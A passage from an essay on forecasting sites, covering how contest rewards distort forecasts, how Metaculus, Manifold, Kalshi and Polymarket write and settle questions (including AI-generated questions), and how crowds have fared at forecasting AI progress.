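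Sites can also recruit people whose mistakes differ from the regulars'. Ten newcomers can make a better combined forecast than ten regulars even if their individual squared errors average 10% larger, provided their errors are less correlated. If the correlation is 0.4 among newcomers and 0.5 among regulars, the newcomers' combined forecast has an expected squared error of 0.506σ², compared with 0.55σ² for the regulars, where σ² is one regular's expected squared error. The newcomers can't be complete novices, though, as PredictionBook users who forecast once had an average Brier score of 0.245, while those with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. People with useful knowledge from outside forecasting are more likely to need paying, or at least persuading. AI forecasters could fill some of the thin questions more cheaply, but copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

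*Crowd Prediction Systems* recommends that managers find and use small, select crowds, and reports that markets and polls are equally good at spotting talent. RAND's programme told its pros what to work on, and a site could direct a small group in the same way to keep neglected questions current. IARPA's 2019 organisers paid each person about $700 for a season. At that rate, fifty forecasters would cost about $35,000, though people with proven records would probably ask for more. Paying a group also makes the site depend on whoever funds it. With 90% monthly retention, a group of fifty would shrink to about 14 in a year unless the site found five replacements every month.

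## What rewards teach forecasters to do

Paying a small group to keep neglected questions current only works if the pay leads them to forecast carefully. A reward can fail because people take it and never return, or because they return but stop reporting what they believe. The table compares forecasting sites' rewards on both points.

| Reward | Reason to come back | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
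| Cash for the top few | Ends with the contest | Rewards exaggeration |
| Cash shared out by score | Modest, but lasts as long as the prizes do | Close to honest if there are many questions |
| Play money | A balance to build up | As accurate as cash on sport, perhaps less so elsewhere |
| Points that add up | Strong for people with spare time | Rewards copying the crowd on many questions |
| Rank by average score | Weak, since one more forecast can lower the average | Honest, but people avoid uncertain questions |
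| Pay per session | Strong until the money runs out | No reason to lie, and little reason to think hard |
| Praise for comments | Lasts while others are reading | Does not depend on the probability given |

### Ten forecasters and one prize

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A prize for the best score changes their aim, because to win they only have to beat everyone else, by any margin.

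Suppose ten people enter a contest with a single yes/no question, where the closest forecast wins a prize, and all of them think the chance is 70%. If they all forecast 70%, they tie and draw lots, so each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them forecasts 95% instead, that person wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 70%. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.27 (0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95²), but the prize doesn't depend on their expected score.

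The others can do the same, so the forecasts climb towards 100%. Once enough people say 100%, a forecaster has a better chance of winning by saying 0%. The contest settles when seven people say 100% and three say 0%, because each again has a 10% chance of winning and nobody can improve their chance by changing their forecast. The average forecast is still 70%, but the median is 100%, and nobody has reported what they believe.

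Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty the strictly best choice. They give the example of the winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, who modeled both the games and what his rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

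### Whether longer contests fix this

Organisers often assume that enough questions will remove the incentive to exaggerate, because luck evens out and exaggeration lowers scores more. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) tested this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* by simulating a perfect forecaster against 30 others, using Metaculus's scoring rule at the time. With five questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

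The winner of the 2022 contest on Scott Alexander's blog, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, gambled even though the contest had 71 questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*, he explains that he looked for outcomes that few of the other 507 entrants would predict. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also move inflation and share prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have if each had stood alone. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant without an invasion, but he saw last place as no worse than second.

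The person who came eighth in the contest used a pseudonym several sentences long to explain that he was being overconfident on purpose. He pointed out that, contrary to the entry form, honesty was not the best strategy for anyone who wanted the "eternal glory" promised to the winner. So status can distort forecasts in the same way as cash.

A strong forecaster may also have reason to be too cautious, according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one entrant knows, for each of many questions, which answer has a 90% chance of being right, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% to everything. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them only if her favoured answer is right on more than 70% of the questions. If she says 70%, it only has to be right on more than 60%. Saying 70% worsens her expected score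 but makes her more likely to win, however many questions the contest has.

Monroe and colleagues did find that two contestants both report close to their beliefs if each thinks they could win but is unsure how good the other is. A contest between strangers of similar ability is therefore more likely to produce honest forecasts than one with a famous favourite.

### Points for people with spare time

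Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked its users mainly by points that added up across questions. Forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so they had an incentive to forecast on everything. A retired enthusiast who earned 5 points on each of 1,000 questions would finish with 5,000 points, while a chip engineer who earned 20 on each of 100 would finish with 2,000, despite scoring four times as much per question.

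Lawsen, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's forecast without thinking. He and Sempere found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. Copied forecasts also make the aggregate slower to respond to news, because they add weight to what the crowd already thinks and people who copy on hundreds of questions rarely go back to update.

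Ranking by average score has the opposite fault. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21. This would drive good forecasters away from the uncertain questions where their help is most useful.

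In November 2023 Metaculus replaced the points with two scores, each with its own ranking. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which is 50% on a yes/no question, and adds up across questions, so it still rewards answering more of them. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and its ranking uses each forecaster's average. In a document on the trade-offs, Metaculus explained that an earlier comparison, with the crowd's own forecast, had given most people negative scores, which many found demoralising and which put people off tournaments. Peer scores average zero across forecasters, so more people can see that they are doing well.

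When the staff first ranked users by average Peer score, the leaders had forecast on fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When they required at least 30 questions, the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. They finally decided to give anyone with fewer than 40 questions a score of zero on each missing one. Someone who averages +40 on ten questions therefore gets +10, and ranks below someone who averages +15 on sixty.

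The new system also gives people a reason to return. Metaculus awards medals every year for forecasts, comments and question writing. A gold medal is worth 10 points towards a user's rank, but its value halves each year, so users who stop forecasting fall in the rankings. Metaculus also awarded medals for past years, back to the site's founding, so that former regulars would have something to come back and see.

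Spare time still helps, because both scores are averaged over a question's lifetime. People too busy to update lose points even if their original judgement was excellent. Copying the crowd's forecast also still works, though hiding that forecast at the start of a question makes it harder. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, some tournament questions give extra weight to forecasts made during that period.

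### Questions that end early

Another flaw affects questions that can end early in only one way. In 2021 Good Judgment Open and Foretell averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was actually open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two countries sign a treaty within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. If they sign, a forecast from the first two weeks counts for the whole score. If they don't, it counts for only 2 weeks in 52. With p as the forecast for those two weeks, the expected penalty from it is

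0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest at about 74%. Someone who believes 10% should therefore say 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen saw something like this in a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast started too high. They doubted anyone had done it deliberately, and one question is weak evidence. But the same flaw would affect any question about whether an AI accident will happen before a certain date. Metaculus avoids it by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between a question's early resolution and its planned closing date. Users who were right can then get a small score, which puzzles them.

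A proper scoring rule can't encourage honest forecasts if forecasters don't expect to be around when they are scored. One of Foretell's best forecasters commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a Yes would earn him many points, but a No would probably take five years to resolve. "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then," he wrote.

### Play money against real money

Economists used to assume that traders forecast better when they risk their own money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. They compared the last prices before noon on game day at TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland, with those at NewsFutures, where traders used play money. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people.

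| Measure | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games the favourite won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Average error, lower is better | 0.439 | 0.436 |

The difference in error is far too small to distinguish from luck. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects cancel out, because cash gives people more reason to do research but also gives more influence to anyone already rich. Play-money traders can only become rich by being right, and some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting balance.

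The result may not apply outside football. Football fans already know a lot about the teams, so traders have little left to discover. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events other than sport. Questions about AI are more like those events, because forecasters have to do research to answer them.

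More evidence for play money has appeared since, but it comes from someone who runs a play-money market. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that his market, Hypermind, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than the British exchange Betfair on four political surprises in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Four events are too few to rule out luck, especially when two of them were about the same candidate. Hypermind's traders can also win real money, because the market shares $5,000 a year among them in proportion to their play-money profits.

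Cash and play money may attract different people even if they produce similar prices. Cash drew many people to sports betting, but Manifold's cash prizes drew fewer than the company expected.

### Markets against polls

Forecasters can also compete without a currency. Good Judgment's researchers ran the first large, long-running experiment to compare markets with scored polls. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. Some traded in a market and competed on earnings, while others gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

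The market's prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polled forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the result for systematic over- or underconfidence. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasting AI risk.

The experiment shows that a site without trading can match a market if it keeps track of who has been right. It doesn't show that scores are a better reward than trading profits, because the teams could share information and the researchers' method of combining forecasts made a large difference. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sports and film events, and found that the markets' advantage was small.

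### Gift cards, titles and praise

SciCast, IARPA's prediction market on science and technology, tried to test whether people forecast more for money or for recognition. For four weeks in May and June 2014, it gave badges on Wednesdays, $25 Amazon gift cards on Fridays and both on Tuesdays. On each of those days it picked 60 forecasts or comments at random to reward. *SciCast Pays Out Big!*, a post on Overcoming Bias, announced the test in advance and so doesn't report the results. The site had been getting fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day, so almost every one made on a prize day would win something unless activity rose.

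The design would have made a clear answer difficult anyway. A regular who planned to forecast on Monday could wait until Tuesday, which would look like a response to the prize but add no forecasts. The rewards also went to any valid forecast, however careless.

SciCast later tried paying for accuracy. Over four months, it offered $2,250 to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135 (Overcoming Bias, *SciCast Pays Huge*). Only about half of the questions counted at any one time, so the organisers could compare accuracy on paid and unpaid questions. This is a better design than prize days. But the drop from $2,250 to $225 gave anyone near fifteenth place a reason to gamble. The contest also rewarded both expected and final points, so people could earn something from questions that hadn't resolved.

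Titles and jobs can act as cut-off prizes too. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, which gives ambitious users near that line a reason to take risks. In 2021 it required at least 100 forecasts, which makes it harder to qualify by luck.

Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use what they share. In 2021, five of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. After a thin first round in a $50,000 tournament on AI progress, the organisers required at least three comments from each participant. Metaculus now picks six top comments each week, mainly by upvotes and by how many readers said a comment had changed their mind. This recognition rewards the sharing that cash prizes discourage, though regulars may also upvote comments that match what they already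 believe.

### Contests that do less damage

One solution is to divide the prize more widely. Since March 2024, Metaculus has given each tournament entrant a share of the pool in proportion to the square of their total Peer score, or nothing if the total is negative. If three people have totals of 300, 200 and 100, they get 64%, 29% and 7%. Forecasters don't have to finish first to win money, so they gain little by exaggerating. Metaculus considers the rule close to proper for the top quarter of forecasters if there are many independent questions. Forecasters with totals near zero still have a small incentive to exaggerate, since they can't lose money.

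Squaring the totals gives back some of the advantage to people with more spare time. Someone who forecasts equally well on 50 questions instead of 25 doubles their total and earns about four times as much. Prizes spread this widely also make worse headlines than a single large one, which is one reason organisers like to have a winner.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery instead. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, and that chance rises or falls with how their score compares with the average of the others. With ten entrants, someone who believed 70% but said 95% would lower their chance from 10% to about 9.4%, so honesty is the better strategy. But even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 20% chance of winning.

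A forecasting contest can run a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. This method encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters treat the questions as unrelated. Questions about AI are often related, since one breakthrough could settle several at once.

A snapshot contest, such as the 2026 Astral Codex Ten contest, scores everyone's forecasts as they stand on one date, so a busy person can compete with someone who checks the news every day. It is also easy to enter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*, about 3,300 people took part in the 2023 contest. But the winner of the 2022 contest, which also scored a single set of forecasts, still shaped his entry to beat the others. A snapshot contest therefore also needs a fairer way to divide the prize.

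Scoring a snapshot also discourages updates, because later forecasts can't win a prize. Metaculus has considered a compromise that would score the forecast each person had in place a tenth of the way through a question's lifetime. On a ten-year question about AI, forecasters would have a year to refine their answers, and the contest would not reward any changes they made in the remaining nine.

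## Who writes the questions and settles them

Forecasters can't earn a score or a prize until someone writes a question and someone rules on how it turned out. Volunteers come back for new subjects and quick results, while sponsors mostly want to know about important things that take years to happen.

Suppose a site's staff write ten questions a month. If each question stays open for three months, the site soon has 30 open questions and settles ten a month. If each stays open for five years, the site builds up to 600 open questions, and nobody gets a result until the sixth year. A crowd that makes 2,000 forecasts a month could give 30 questions about 67 forecasts each, but 600 questions only about three each. Metaculus tries to approve only as many questions as can get proper attention, so every slow question it accepts takes some attention from quick ones.

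### From a worry to a question

Many people would like a forecast for "Will AI agents cause serious harm?", but the question fails a test in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A genuine clairvoyant must be able to tell for certain whether the event happened, and here they couldn't because "serious" is undefined. The guidelines include a similar example that fails, on whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators did not supply.

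The wording in this table is invented, but the steps follow the guidelines.

| Step | Wording added | What the question now misses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | At least one death or $100 million in damage | Near misses, and harm that builds up slowly |
| Define the agent | An AI system acting without a person's approval of each step | Accidents in which somebody clicked "approve" without reading |
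| Name a source | A national safety regulator publishes a finding that the system was the cause | Harm that nobody investigates or that a company hides |
| Set a deadline | By 31 December 2028 | Later harm, and earlier harm still under investigation |

An administrator could probably settle the finished question in 15 minutes, roughly the most that Metaculus allows unless a question is unusually important. But the forecast now depends on regulators as well as on AI. If there is a 30% chance of such an accident, and half of these accidents would lead to a finding in time, the right forecast is 15%. If regulators speed up and 80% of these accidents would lead to a finding in time, the right forecast rises to 24%, even though AI is no more dangerous.

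The hardest part of writing a question is choosing the source that will be used to settle it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on an official body using particular words, such as whether a US agency will conclude that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Officials under pressure tend to choose vague words. Questions that depend on an official finding about an AI accident have the same weakness, but without such a finding an administrator would have to investigate the accident personally.

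A question about AI agents might also resolve Yes because a faulty trading program lost $100 million, though few people who worry about AI agents have that in mind. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "spurious resolutions" among the common failures of questions about AI.

Even careful wording can become unclear within a few years. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide.

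### Editors, authors and exchanges

Metaculus and RAND relied on editors. On Metaculus, every proposal waits for volunteer moderators, usually for no more than a week or two, which limits output. Metaculus published about 70 questions a month on average up to September 2022, and RAND published about ten a month in 2024. Editing also misses some problems, and Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*).

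RAND lost far more, scoring only 298 of its 409 questions. If it voided questions at Metaculus's rate, voiding would explain about 33 of the 111 missing ones. Many of the remaining 78 may still have been open when the platform closed, in which case the shutdown mostly eliminated questions that were slow to resolve. If the unscored questions attracted as many forecasts as the others, RAND's volunteers never received scores for about 55,000 forecasts.

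Authors on Manifold settle their own questions, and Manifold said in an early FAQ that nothing would happen if an author ruled wrongly. Moderators now overturn rulings that everyone agrees are wrong, but they let a ruling stand if it can be defended, even poorly. They can also settle a neglected question, after giving the author a day to reply if the author is active. If the criteria are unclear and the author can't be persuaded to rule, three moderators decide, and they void the question unless they all agree. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* conceded that most Manifold questions were probably too imprecise.

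Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts settle, and winners usually get their money within hours of the decision, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of between two hours and two days. A first dispute restarts the process, and a later one can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their cryptocurrency, so everyone has a reason to vote for the outcome they expect the majority to choose, which is usually the true one.

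Polymarket's records are public, so its disputes are the easiest to count. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or 1%. Market creators also issued 1,549 clarifications of the rules, about one for every 120 questions. These figures don't measure how often rulings are wrong, because some disputes are groundless and some wrong rulings go undisputed.

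| | Metaculus | Manifold | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Staff, and users after review | Any user | The exchange | The exchange |
| Who rules | Administrators | The author, then moderators | Staff | A proposer, then a token vote |
| Output | About 70 questions a month up to 2022 | No editorial limit | About 5,000 rulings a month | More than 185,000 questions so far |
| Time to settle | Depends on administrators | Up to the author | Usually hours | Two hours to several weeks |
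| Known failures | About 8% annulled | Rate unknown | Rate unknown | About 1% disputed |

The figure for Kalshi is from Astral Codex Ten, which also collected some of the best-known disputes. Most arose from unclear rules, but in one case the Polymarket vote failed. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal reopened the question when they expected Polymarket's staff to be away and few people to vote. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be No. Voters normally follow such announcements, but it was too late to switch. Polymarket then changed its opinion, and the vote ended 99% for Yes.

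### Kalshi and the death of Khamenei

Kalshi sold contracts on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be "out as Supreme Leader" before various dates. US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. Many holders of Yes contracts expected $1 per contract, but Kalshi applied a clause for a leader who "leaves solely because they have died" (quoted in the *Risch v Kalshi complaint*, 2026) and paid them the last price before his death.

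Itay Golan, a trader in New York, bought 1,436 Yes contracts with a deadline of 1 April for about 40 cents each. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) alleges that Kalshi paid him 29 cents each, or $416.44 in total, so he lost about $182 after fees. A normal Yes settlement would have paid $1,436. He also alleges that Kalshi gave him inconsistent explanations. He says it told him that people who bought before the death would get the last fair price, that it would reimburse people who paid more afterwards, and that the price at 1:14 a.m. had been 2 cents. That price may have been for a contract with an earlier deadline.

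Traders had bet about $54 million on Kalshi's market on Iran's leader. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the clause by saying it "keeps the rules simple" and promised to refund all fees. Golan argues that Kalshi didn't make the clause clear to buyers, and says the company has admitted that many users did not fully understand the rules.

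The clause also changed what the price meant. Suppose traders understood it and thought that, before the deadline, Khamenei had a 10% chance of leaving office alive and a 30% chance of dying in office. With p as the price, a contract was worth 0.1 × $1 + 0.3 × p, so p = 0.1/0.7, or about 14 cents. Anyone who read that as the chance that he would be out of office by the deadline would have been badly wrong, since that chance was 40%. If some traders knew about the clause and others didn't, the price had no clear meaning.

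Kalshi had some reason for the clause, because a contract that paid out in full on his death would have been close to a bet on an assassination, which US regulators can forbid. Metaculus also discourages questions about an individual's death and questions that might reward harmful acts. A contract on deaths caused by AI would raise the same concern, so an exchange might refuse to list it or exclude the outcome that people wanted to forecast.

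### One AI result, two answers

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved the mathematics part Yes. Polymarket had a $1 million market on much the same event, but its rules named two separate projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, as the sources for settling it. Its Yes contracts were trading at a tenth of a cent around the end of 2025, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, so traders were almost certain it would settle No.

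Manifold's answer was more useful to anyone who wanted to know what AI could do. Polymarket's sources seemed sensible when it wrote the rules, and following those rules was fair to people who had read them. The two answers differed because of a part of the wording that most readers would skip.

### Questions written and settled by AI

Language models can now do much of this work. Bosse and colleagues at the AI forecasting company FutureSearch started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and other agents turned these into 14,073 full questions with resolution criteria. Separate agents then rated each question on whether it was worth forecasting, whether it was clear and whether an AI could settle it later. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499,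 or about one in nine.

All the questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Three AI agents then judged the outcome of each, and a fourth agent, running on a different model, decided when they disagreed. To check these judgments, an experienced forecaster settled 100 of the questions by hand.

| Measure | AI system | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulling | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
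| Wrong rulings | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The AI system's annulment rate was about half that of Metaculus, but the comparison favours the system because its questions lasted less than three months, while many on Metaculus run for years and have more time to go wrong. Experienced forecasters also rejected 8% of a sample of the system's questions as flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

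Three of the 100 questions had no answer and needed annulling, but the agents caught only one. They also struggled to confirm that something had not happened if the news would not have covered it, or if the answer was in a database they had to search. A hidden AI accident would present both problems.

Automation still saves a lot of time. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help, so 1,499 questions would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work. An earlier system in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also had an error rate under 5%, but it took its questions from news articles about events that had already happened. Neither result shows that an AI could write a ten-year question that would still make sense when the ten years were up.

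### What decision-makers would ask

Making questions easier to write doesn't help if they are the wrong questions. Astral Codex Ten lists some questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling chips to China would help China win the AI race. Exchanges offer few questions like these because they take too long to resolve, depend on a condition or are hard to settle, and because sport is easier to sell.

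Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Metaculus offers pairs of conditional questions for this, such as the chance of an AI accident if a government requires licences for AI agents and the chance if it doesn't. Metaculus always annuls one question in each pair, so half the forecasts never get a score.

A bigger problem is that a government's choice of policy depends on the risk it faces. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI agents turn out to be dangerous. If they are, the government has an 80% chance of requiring licences, which would cut the chance of an accident from 50% to 40%. If they aren't, it has a 10% chance of requiring licences, which would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 4%. Licences reduce the risk by a fifth either way. But the correct forecasts are a 28% chance of an accident with licences and 7% without, because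 a government that requires licences is probably facing dangerous agents. An official who read the difference between these forecasts as the effect of licences would reject a policy that works.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that prediction markets can't take bets directly on a policy's effect, because they can only pay out on observable events. Sylvain Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, proposed asking forecasters about the effect anyway. Nobody could score the answers, but the site could give more weight to people with good records on other questions.

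Chevalier also proposed that forecasters and decision-makers write questions together. Metaculus would hold contests to find the events that would change a forecast the most, and would combine several precise questions into an index that measures something vague. An index of harm from AI agents might include regulators' findings, court rulings and insurance claims, so it would miss less harm than any one of them. But somebody would have to decide how much each counted, and people who disagree about AI would probably disagree about that too. Chevalier reported no results from these plans.

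Metaculus can also keep a question closer to what people care about by appointing a Resolution Council, a named person or group who decides how the question resolves. It can do this for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1%. A well-informed judge could then decide what counts as "serious harm", though forecasters would partly be predicting the judge. If a council member isn't available, Metaculus may choose a replacement, and on a ten-year question forecasters couldn't know who that would be.

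## What crowds have achieved on questions about AI

By spring 2023 Metaculus had resolved 152 questions about AI, and other groups have since scored their own forecasts. Nearly all of this record concerns AI progress, such as test scores, company revenue and the price of computing power. Nobody has been scored on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and many of the forecasts run to 2100.

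### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasters. The questions were due to resolve between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Forecasters gave a range of possible values and put more probability on the ones they thought more likely. Prieto used a log score, which is zero for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the allowed range and rises as they put more of it near the true value. The crowd averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 across all questions of this type on Metaculus. It beat the even spread on about 70% of the questions, so its forecasts were informative, but only slightly.

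The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the crowd looked unbiased. Prieto doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. One group tracked a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

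Forecasts were about as accurate on questions resolved within a year of closing as on those resolved about two years after. Accuracy also didn't improve with crowd size, but every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and extra people help little once a crowd is that large.

A smaller series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 did better, scoring 1.766 on its 11 numerical questions. Its forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety specialists. Eleven questions are too few to prove that recruiting forecasters works better than offering prizes, and these questions may have been easier.

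### Better than a coin toss

In March 2023 a critic calculated that the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small part of the record. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions, the crowd scored 0.207, and an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. On 88 numerical questions the crowd's error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

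A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to score 0.207 on questions whose true probability is about 29% or 71%, and AI questions may be closer to 50% than most. When Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same 64 questions, that crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance. The record shows that the real crowd wasn't just guessing, but 64 questions are too few to show whether it was well calibrated.

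The 152 questions also covered very different subjects, including export bans, laws, funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of them does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked about both the near and the very distant future. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results to estimate the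 danger of engineered pandemics, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Some dropped out, so the final forecasts come from those with the time and patience to finish.

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI had reached by 2025.

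| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had earned that title with accurate forecasts of world events, but they were less accurate on AI. The experts did better, but still gave each result less than a 50% chance.

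The same people disagreed widely about the distant questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. FRI found no clear relationship between accuracy on the near-term questions and estimates of long-run risk, so the resolved questions don't show which group to believe about extinction.

### Too slow again

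Most forecasts made in 2025 again underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including some from the expert panel LEAP, with what AI had done by autumn 2026. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

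AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

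Some experts told Alexander that this is not a real anomaly, because AI questions share causes and so forecasters' errors on them are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue. A forecaster who thought it equally likely to continue or stop might have chosen numbers halfway between the two outcomes. If the faster progress then continued, that forecaster would be too low on twenty benchmarks at once, but all twenty misses would have the same cause and should count as one. This defence is harder to accept for the whole period, because forecasters were also too low on benchmarks in the tournament Prieto analysed and in the XPT.

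One partial exception is a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The survey probably attracted people who followed AI closely. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, so errors from a wrong assumption about the trend had less time to build up.

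Todd identifies a mistake that platforms could teach people to avoid, which is to add a fixed number of points each year to benchmark scores that often grow by a steady multiple. On that kind of trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points gives a forecast of 6% for the next year, while the trend points to 8%. Three years after that, adding two points a year gives 12%, and doubling each year gives 64%.

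### The date of AGI

Metaculus also asks when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, do well on an exam across many subjects, solve coding problems like those in job interviews and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

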